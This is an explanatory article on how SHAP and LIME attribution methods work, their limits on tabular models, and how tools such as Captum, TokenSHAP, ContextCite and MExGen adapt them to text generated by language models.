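# Why Explainability Tools Built for Tabular Data Mislead on Generative Models

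## What do SHAP and LIME compute?

SHAP and LIME explain a single prediction of a model by producing an *attribution*, a set of scores for how much each piece of the input contributed to the output. Both are *perturbation-based*, meaning that they change or remove pieces of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. They don't need to look inside the model, so a bank can use them on a model it bought and cannot inspect. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a calculation from game theory. Researchers now apply both methods to large language models, where how much the scores mean depends on what the methods calculate.

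SHAP and LIME are best suited to tables. Each row is, say, a loan applicant, and each column has a name and a fixed meaning, such as income, debt, or years at the current address. The model turns the row into one number, such as the probability that the applicant will repay, and the same row gives the same number every time. Calls to the model also take little compute, so one explanation can use thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, here 1,000) in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered inputs.

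Much everyday use of SHAP and LIME is on tabular data. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI applied some explainability method. The most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs (72%), and SHAP (64%). The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which typically adds up many small decision trees and does well on tables. It made up 32% of use cases, while transformer-based models, which include large language models, made up 10%. In medicine, the review *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that SHAP and LIME were the dominant methods for structured data.

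SHAP and LIME are used mainly on tabular data, but they weren't designed only for it. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME for text and images from the start. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This was a useful finding about a text model, but the model's output was still one probability for one of two labels.

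### LIME

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the input being explained.

1. Describe the text as a row of switches, one per word, with 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent".
2. Make altered copies by switching off words at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a small linear model that predicts the model's outputs from the switches, counting errors on close copies more heavily.
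5. Read off the coefficients. A positive one means that the word pushed the output up, a negative one that it pushed it down.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $x$ is the input, $f$ the model, $G$ the set of simple models under consideration and $g$ one of them. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps $g$ short, in practice by capping the number of words at some $K$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$:

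$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z'$ is the row of switches for an altered copy, $z$ is the copy itself, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. The value $f(z)$ has to be a single number, the *output score*. For a classifier, this is the probability of one class that the user picks beforehand.

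Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* applies the method to a spam filter for YouTube comments, which is a deep decision tree. LIME splits the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" into seven words, counting the smiley as one, and makes altered copies with some of the words removed. The filter gives a spam probability of 0.99 to the two copies that keep "channel!" and 0.17 to the three that don't. Each copy is weighted by the share of words it keeps, so a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.86. In the fitted model, "channel!" has a coefficient of about 6.2, while "visit" and the smiley have coefficients of zero. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", LIME gives every word a coefficient of zero because the predicted class stays the same whichever word is removed.

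For tables, LIME's software instead draws a new value for each column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and spread, then weights the artificial rows by their distance from the real one. Molnar concedes in his chapter that nobody has a good rule for setting the width of the neighbourhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches can explain that label, because the tone is in all of them. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it accurately. The user can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies and report the fit with the scores.

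### The Shapley value and SHAP

SHAP starts from an older problem: several people earn something together, and they have to divide it. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, credits the solution to Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953. Take a set $N$ of $n$ players. A *coalition* $S$ is a subset of them that takes part while the others count as absent, and $v(S)$ is what that coalition earns. The share of player $i$ is

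$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the value player $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average value $i$ adds across all joining orders. When explaining a prediction, the players are the pieces of the input, and $v(S)$ is the output score with only the pieces in $S$ present.

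Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, set out the properties that make this rule attractive:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole. Lee (2022), the co-author of SHAP, writes this in lecture slides as $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$: the full output score minus the score with nothing present.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
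- **Null player.** A player who never adds anything gets zero.

Only one rule satisfies these three conditions and a fourth, linearity, which requires that when two games are added, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

An invented credit model with two columns, income (I) and debt (D), is small enough to work through by hand. Let $v$ be the predicted probability that one applicant repays, given the columns known. The prediction is $v(\varnothing) = 0.50$ with neither column, $v(I) = 0.70$ with income alone, $v(D) = 0.40$ with debt alone, and $v(I,D) = 0.55$ with both. The columns can be added in two orders, income first or debt first.

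| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 |
| Debt, then income | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | **+0.175** | **−0.125** |

Averaging over orders makes the scores add up to 0.05, the difference between 0.50 and 0.55. A cruder method would drop one column at a time from the full row. That gives income +0.15 and debt −0.15, which add up to zero even though the prediction rose by 0.05.

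A real credit model cannot run on a row with a missing value, so someone has to decide what $v(I)$ means. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected prediction given the columns that are present. To estimate it, they usually assume that the columns vary independently. The program then fills the empty debt column with values from other people's rows and averages the predictions. This method of handling missing columns is a *removal rule*. Other removal rules delete or mask the missing piece. Efficiency holds under any of these rules, so scores that add up correctly are not evidence that the rule was sensible.

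Then there is the number of coalitions, which doubles with every column. Two columns make 4 coalitions, ten make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. SHAP therefore estimates. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes its two main shortcuts there, Tree SHAP and Kernel SHAP. Tree SHAP exploits the structure of decision trees and, as *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* notes, runs in polynomial time, so its cost no longer doubles with each column. Kernel SHAP works for any model, and it is really LIME's regression with different weights. A coalition with $s$ of $M$ features present gets the weight

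$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}$$

With ten features, the formula gives a coalition of one feature a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five a weight of about 0.0014. It gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the original model's output exactly for both. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights over all coalitions returns the Shapley values. In practice, the program runs the regression on a sample of coalitions.

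The credit model shows how much the coefficients depend on the weights. If the full row gets a weight of 1, a row with one column missing 0.5 and the empty row 0, as in the spam example, a LIME-style fit passes exactly through the three points with nonzero weight. Its coefficients are +0.15 for income and −0.15 for debt. Kernel SHAP fits the empty and full rows exactly, at 0.50 and 0.55, and splits the remaining error equally between the two single-column coalitions, which gives +0.175 and −0.125. Both calculations are correct, but they summarise the same four numbers differently, so someone who reads "debt: −0.15" in a report needs to know which method produced it.

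LIME and five other methods all express a prediction as a base value plus one score per feature. Lundberg and Lee argued for their method by showing that, within this form, only the Shapley values satisfy three requirements at once: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. These requirements determine the scores for a given $v$, but they don't determine which $v$ to use.

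### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. Molnar's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens ("Krusty" becomes "Kr" and "usty"). Given these eight tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. In this example, the most probable next token is "No", at about 36%.

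Molnar argues that up to this point, a language model is a classifier with an enormous number of classes. SHAP or LIME can run on it much as they do on the spam filter, with the log probability of "No" as the output score. Molnar estimates that even for this one token, Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred calls to the model.

Next, the software picks a token, usually by drawing at random according to the probabilities, though it could always take the most probable one. A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Many systems also use *top-p sampling*, which restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities total more than a threshold.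 With a threshold of 0.8, only the first two tokens would remain.

The chosen token then joins the end of the input, and the model runs again on the longer text, repeating this until it produces a token that marks the end. Each chosen token therefore changes the probabilities of all later tokens, so an answer that begins with "No" can continue quite differently from one that begins with "Well". The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, and, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the reasons the model gives for its answer can vary too. The amount to explain also grows. With eight input tokens and six output tokens, a token-by-token attribution has 48 scores. To get a single score per input token, someone must first choose one number to represent the whole answer.

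### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness and plausibility should be kept separate. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg write that this may be the worst case if the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

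Jacovi and Goldberg include Lundberg and Lee among those who blur the distinction. Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP in 2017 partly by showing that it agreed with people. Participants learned about a sickness score that was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and then divided the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom 1, and its scores matched the participants' answers much better than LIME's did. This agreement is some evidence that SHAP's explanation is accurate, because people can see how such a simple rule produces the score, which nobody can do for a network with billions of weights.

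An explanation can be more or less faithful to a model. Any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to assess whether it is faithful enough for a given use rather than look for a single counterexample. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody observes the model's decision process directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validity of those tests as an open problem.

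*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or changes something irrelevant. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) reviews earlier work, much of which compares the explanations of similar inputs. Conti and colleagues instead run the same explainer many times on the same input and check how far down the ranking of features stays the same. The ranking can change between runs even when the model is deterministic, because LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP choose their altered inputs at random. Stability also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model, since an explainer that gave every loan applicant the same feature scores would be perfectly stable.

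### Assumptions that text generation breaks

A credit model on a table meets the following assumptions, at least roughly. A language model that writes free text does not.

- The input is a fixed set of named columns.
- Each piece of the input keeps its meaning when other pieces are absent.
- An altered input still resembles the data from which the model learned.
- The output is a single number.
- The same input always gives the same output.
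- Calls to the model are cheap enough to make by the thousand.

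## How reliable are they on tabular data?

SHAP and LIME can mislead users even on tabular data, where the assumptions listed above roughly hold. Some of the problems with using them to explain generated text would therefore remain even if text met those assumptions.

### What an exact Shapley value answers

For models made of decision trees, Tree SHAP calculates Shapley values exactly instead of estimating them from a sample of coalitions. Given a rule for removing columns, each value correctly measures how far a column moved the prediction away from the average one, averaged over all the orders in which the columns could be added. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that SHAP rankings are often unreliable, but accepts that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly.

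Exactness has the practical benefit of making scores repeatable. Tree SHAP in its usual form gives the same scores every time for the same model. By contrast, Caraker and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on a single neural network trained on breast cancer data, drawing a different set of 50 background rows each time to stand in for missing values. Of the 435 pairs of columns, 47 swapped places in the importance ranking in more than a tenth of the runs. With 200 background rows, that number fell to 18.

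People can easily misread a SHAP score even when it is correct. In a linear model with independent columns, a column's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each extra thousand of income adds 2 points to a credit score, and an applicant earns 10 thousand less than average. Income then gets a SHAP score of −20, which someone might take to mean that higher income lowers the credit score, although in this model it always raises it.

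Such misreadings appear in published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) screened more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them. In 42% of these, the researchers drew conclusions about the data, such as what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, rather than about the model. When Ragodos and colleagues simulated data with a known linear relationship, the SHAP and LIME scores typically failed to match the true effects, even in sign.

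### Predicting what a change would do

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP scores can be no better than guessing at predicting what a model would do with a different input. A rejected applicant usually wants to know whether earning more would help, and a hospital may want to know whether its X-ray model reacts to a watermark on the image. Both questions require this kind of prediction.

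An invented example shows why. Two models predict the probability of repayment from a single column, income. The applicant earns 50 thousand, and the baseline is four other people.

| Income (thousands) | 20 | 40 | 50 (applicant) | 60 | 80 | Baseline average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

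With only one column, efficiency requires the score to be 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 in both models. But if the applicant earned 60 thousand, the prediction would rise in model A and fall in model B, and nobody could tell from the score which model the bank was using.

The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies efficiency (which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness) and a form of linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per column, each column gets the score its own function would give it. SHAP meets both requirements. The theorem does not apply to LIME, because LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction minus the baseline average.

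There are also two conditions on the setting:

- The column can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own, and some of the baseline data lie outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour near the applicant's value, it must contain models that behave that way there and are made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

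Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis, for example "the prediction rises with income", with nothing to go on but the scores. *Specificity* is the probability that the user keeps the hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* the probability that the user rejects it when it is false, each taken for the least favourable model. Under the conditions above, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

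$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), and so does always answering "it rises" (1 + 0). The result applies both to the direction of an effect and to whether the model reacts to a column at all. So a positive score doesn't mean that raising the value would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the column is irrelevant.

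This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on models trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They compared the scores with what happened when they moved one feature up or down by as much as a tenth of its range. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input) did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but not on others. No method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments used neural networks, so they don't measure how often SHAP fails on the boosted trees that many banks use.

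The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to name the task precisely and test it on the model directly. If the question is whether a higher income would change the decision, the bank can run the model with a higher income. They also calculated how many runs a simple random search needs. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$ of the current value. With $n$ random trials of one column, the search never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability

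$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, an effect of 1% and a change of 5%, five trials give a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is practical for a small model on tabular data.

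### Correlated columns and retraining

Columns in real tables often carry overlapping information, as income and debt-to-income ratio do. Two training runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that rely on different members of such a pair. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of the columns can then have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it puts one column above another whenever the model's own attribution scores do.
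- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of columns, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues.

Suppose one training run gives a model in which income scores higher than debt, and another gives a model with the opposite order. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, where debt scores higher, so it is not faithful. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so replacing SHAP with another attribution method does not help if retraining can reverse that method's order too.

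How often this matters depends on the data. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked the columns by the average size of their SHAP scores. In 52 of the datasets (68%), there was at least one pair of correlated columns that more than 10% of the models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. Among datasets with fewer than 20 columns, the share was 35%. A dataset counts even if it has only one such pair, so these percentages don't measure how much of a typical ranking is unstable.

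Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender that has to tell rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. If SHAP ranks income first in about half of the retrained models and debt-to-income ratio first in the rest, the reason in the letter depends on the random seed. The even split is hypothetical. When they simulated credit data with these two columns, the order flipped in 8% of cases, even though the columns were almost perfectly correlated. The result was more worrying in a simulation with five overlapping kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, where 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants had a different top reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

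The ranking becomes arbitrary when columns are both correlated and about equally important. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of columns but no unstable pairs, because one column in each correlated pair clearly mattered more.

The proposed remedy is to train many models, usually at least 25, and average their SHAP scores. Interchangeable columns then get roughly equal scores, and the lender can report them as a group. In one test on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging cut the rate of reversals from about 19% to 4%. Sometimes 25 models are not enough. For two nearly identical measurements in the breast cancer data, the order still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping only with 50.

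If the bank keeps the same model, exact SHAP scores for it stay the same, and they describe the model that made the decision. Averaging the scores across models trained the same way shows what such models tend to rely on. That is useful to an auditor or a scientist, but it may differ from what the bank's model relied on for a particular applicant.

### Conflicting and manipulated explanations

Different methods can give different explanations for the same prediction from the same model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

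Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. One dataset had seven columns of information about 4,937 criminal defendants. A neural network was trained to predict whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, had rated each defendant at high or low risk of reoffending, and each method ranked the columns by their importance to the network's prediction. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so columns near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 columns.

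Some disagreement is expected because each method summarises the model in its own way, as LIME and Kernel SHAP did with the invented credit model. In practice, users don't know which summary fits their question. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the explainers agree more. That would give users fewer conflicts to resolve, but two methods can agree and still both be wrong.

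A dishonest developer can also exploit the tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely on a protected attribute, such as race or gender. They used data on 6,172 defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They disguised the classifiers by taking advantage of noticeable differences between real rows and the altered ones that LIME and SHAP feed to a model. In the simplest version of the attack, the protected attribute was no longer the top-ranked feature in LIME's explanations for 91% to 100% of the test cases and in SHAP's for 84% to 100%, depending on the dataset.

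Classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased ones on every test case, but those built to fool SHAP matched them on only 75% to 91% of cases. Classifiers designed against LIME also failed to fool SHAP. The experiment means that a regulator cannot clear a model of discrimination just because the developer's SHAP plots look harmless, though it is not evidence that ordinary models hide their biases.

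Users can misread explanations even when no developer is trying to mislead them. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. People who don't understand the tools can easily put too much trust in a clear chart of feature scores.

### Which faults carry over to text

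Explanation methods also disagree with each other on text. Krishna and colleagues trained a small neural network to sort news sentences into four topics and compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in both lists at the same rank. The methods disagreed more than they had on tables, and this model was still a classifier that output a single label.

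A word's score can also differ from the effect of changing that word, although the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply directly. They proved it for continuous inputs and expect it to hold for discrete ones with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. For example, suppose a model gives the review "not bad" a 0.60 probability of being positive, "bad" alone 0.25, "not" alone 0.15 and an empty review 0.50. Adding "not" to the empty review lowers the probability by 0.35, and adding it to "bad" raises the probability by 0.35. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these two changes, which is zero, yet deleting "not" from the full review would lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.25.

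Text has the same weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, because a sentence with half its words missing is easy to tell from a real one. Users can also read too much into explanations of text models, a risk that depends more on the user than on the data.

The retraining problem matters less to a company that uses a language model it did not train. The model stays fixed until the provider replaces it, so changes in an explanation from one run to the next must have other causes. But if the provider releases a new version, the company cannot train 25 copies and average their scores. It also cannot use Tree SHAP's exact calculation, the best argument for using SHAP on tables, because that calculation works only for decision trees.

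## How are they adapted to generated text?

To run SHAP or LIME on generated text, an engineer has to choose which pieces of the prompt to switch on and off, which number to use as the output score, and how many combinations of pieces to try. With a table of credit data, the first two choices are nearly automatic, because the pieces are the columns and the output score is the predicted probability. With text, there are many reasonable options for both, and the resulting attributions measure something different for each option.

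*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, to language models. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) introduced a method that needs only the text of the model's replies. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) and *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the tool MExGen, deal with replies, such as summaries of news articles, that draw on a supplied document.

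| Tool | Pieces | Output score | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Tokens, or segments the user defines | Log probability of a fixed reply | Depends on the method the user picks |
| TokenSHAP | Tokens or longer strings | Overlap in wording between the new reply and the original | One per token, plus a random sample |
| ContextCite | Usually sentences | Log odds of a fixed reply, or of one statement in it | 32 to 256 in the tests |
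| MExGen | Paragraphs, sentences, phrases, words | Log probability, or one of five comparisons of texts | Often 5 or 10 per piece |

### Which pieces?

Tokens are the obvious pieces of a prompt to score because the model already works with them, but they often mean little to a reader. Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* has the model complete a prompt about the personal interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. The software splits "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m", and a separate score for "m" isn't useful. Captum therefore lets the user treat "Palm Coast" as one piece, or group the city and state together. If the city and state are grouped, they share one score, and the reader can't tell which of them mattered.

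Programmers have a similar problem with prompts that ask for code. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) groups the prompt's tokens into units a developer would recognise, such as the task description, a rule about upper and lower case, and a definition of which letters count as vowels. If the rule scores near zero, the model may have ignored it or may have followed it without needing to be told, so the developer still has to check the code to find out which.

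Sentences are a practical unit for long documents because a person can look them up and read them. But a reader may want to trace one number, year or name in the reply, and Xiao, Zhu and colleagues argue in *TokenShapley* that sentence-level methods fall short for this.

Grouping also affects the scores. Captum's tutorial describes a model that predicts golf as a hobby if a person either is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. Suppose the probability of golf is 0.8 with either fact or both, and 0.2 with neither. Three different results are then correct for the same model. Removing one fact at a time doesn't change the probability, so each fact scores zero. Shapley values give each fact 0.3. If the engineer treats the two facts as one piece, that piece scores 0.6.

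The engineer also decides what to leave out of the analysis. ContextCite removes parts of the supplied document but never the user's question. MExGen lets the engineer exclude the system prompt, the instructions a deployer puts before every conversation. If a lender's system prompt contained a rule against applicants under 21, an attribution that held those instructions fixed might score the applicant's age highly, but it couldn't score the rule.

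### Which number stands for the reply?

One option is to keep the original reply fixed and measure how probable it would have been after an altered prompt. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the log probability is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Captum uses this sum. MExGen divides it by the number of tokens. ContextCite uses the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model can predict any number, but a probability must be between 0 and 1.

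Captum can also keep the terms of the sum separate and score every prompt token against every reply token. The tutorial's example has 18 prompt tokens and 15 reply tokens, which gives a table of 270 scores. According to Captum's documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*, this table is not available with LIME or Kernel SHAP, which return only one score per piece for the whole reply.

An engineer can request an attribution for a reply that the model did not write. In the tutorial, the model lists travel, golf and hiking, but the engineer asks for an attribution of "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." Engineers can use this to find out why a model did not give some other answer, but it also means that anyone who receives such a chart should check that it explains the reply the customer got.

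Even with log probabilities, the ranking depends on how much of the reply the score covers. Miglani and colleagues calculated Shapley values for a reply listing Dave's hobbies. For golf alone, "Palm Coast" has the highest score at 1.08, followed by "lawyer" at 0.76. But "Palm Coast" scores −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. Shapley values are linear, so the scores for the three hobbies can be added. "Lawyer" then has the highest total at 0.59, while "Palm Coast" has −0.07.

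The other option is to let the model write a new reply to each altered prompt and compare that reply with the original one. TokenSHAP compares them using TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives more weight to rare ones. The output score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of weighted counts, which is 1 for identical wording and 0 if the replies share no words.

This can go wrong. Suppose a lender asks a model to decide on a loan application and write to the applicant. The prompt includes the sentences "The applicant missed two payments" and "Write formally", which are the two pieces. The similarities below use plain word counts to keep the arithmetic short.

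| Sentences kept | Reply | Similarity to the original | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | We regret to inform you that your application has been refused. | 1.00 | 1 |
| Missed payments only | Sorry, we have refused your application. | 0.49 | 1 |
| Formality only | We are pleased to inform you that your application has been approved. | 0.78 | 0 |
| Neither | Good news, we have approved your application! | 0.34 | 0 |

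When similarity is the output score, "Write formally" has a Shapley value of 0.47 and the missed payments have a value of 0.18. When the score is the label in the last column, the missed payments get 1 and the instruction gets 0. Giving rare words more weight, as TF-IDF does, doesn't change the ranking based on similarity. An applicant given the similarity-based explanation would read that the tone of the letter mattered more than the payment history, which is true of the letter's wording but false of the decision.

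The log probability of a fixed reply has a similar weakness. Without "Write formally", the model would probably open with "Sorry", so the original letter becomes much less probable even though the decision is the same. In a medical example from *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give the same advice in different tokens.

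Comparing texts by meaning should work better than counting words. MExGen can compare texts in five ways. One measures the similarity of their *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Another, BERTScore, matches the words of two texts by their embeddings in context, and a third estimates how likely one text is to imply the other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the same pieces with each of the five. The embedding and BERTScore rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The log probability ranking differed from all five, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.58.

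Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probability where it is available, because its rankings performed well whichever score they tested with. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company, however, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations better described how the model had produced a summary, against 35% for log probability. The participants could judge only how convincing the explanations looked, so this is evidence about plausibility, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure faithfulness.

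A label such as "refused" comes closest to what an applicant wants explained, but it is coarse. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.60, a model that always picks the more probable answer still refuses, and the sentence is assigned no effect. The engineer can instead generate many replies per coalition and use the share that are refusals. Explaining one letter with 200 coalitions and 20 replies for each takes 4,000 calls.

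### Which models give log probabilities?

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read every log probability, but customers of the large commercial providers often can't. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents an interface to the Claude models that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. This interface ignores requests for log probabilities. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also returns an error if the user sets the temperature below 1, so an engineer who compares output texts instead can't reduce the randomness that way.

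OpenAI's models give partial access to log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers obtained them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in requests that switched reasoning off, though some requests for two or more alternative tokens failed. Some other GPT-5 models return an error message stating that reasoning models do not support the feature. Another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the list of log probabilities comes back empty when the reply has to follow a fixed format, which is a common way to make a model return a label.

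Google, by contrast, announced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users have since reported that the feature stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1 (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*), and that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash still returns them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). These reports are users' tests of particular versions, not official policy, so a deployer should send a test request before promising anyone an explanation that needs log probabilities.

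Partial access may not be enough to score a fixed reply. These interfaces return values only for the tokens the model has just generated and at most a few alternatives to each. The engineer needs the probability of the original tokens after the prompt is altered, even those that have become very unlikely.

### How many coalitions?

A prompt with 20 sentences has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 coalitions. At one second per call, trying them all would take about 12 days. An engineer might instead make 200 calls, which takes a little over three minutes and covers about 0.02% of the coalitions. The tool then has to estimate the rest using assumptions about how the sentences combine.

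Calls also differ in how much computation they take. When the reply is fixed, the software can append it to the prompt and score all its tokens in one run of the model, as Captum can do. Generating a new reply of 100 tokens takes 100 sequential steps. Comparing texts therefore usually takes more computation, but it works with every provider.

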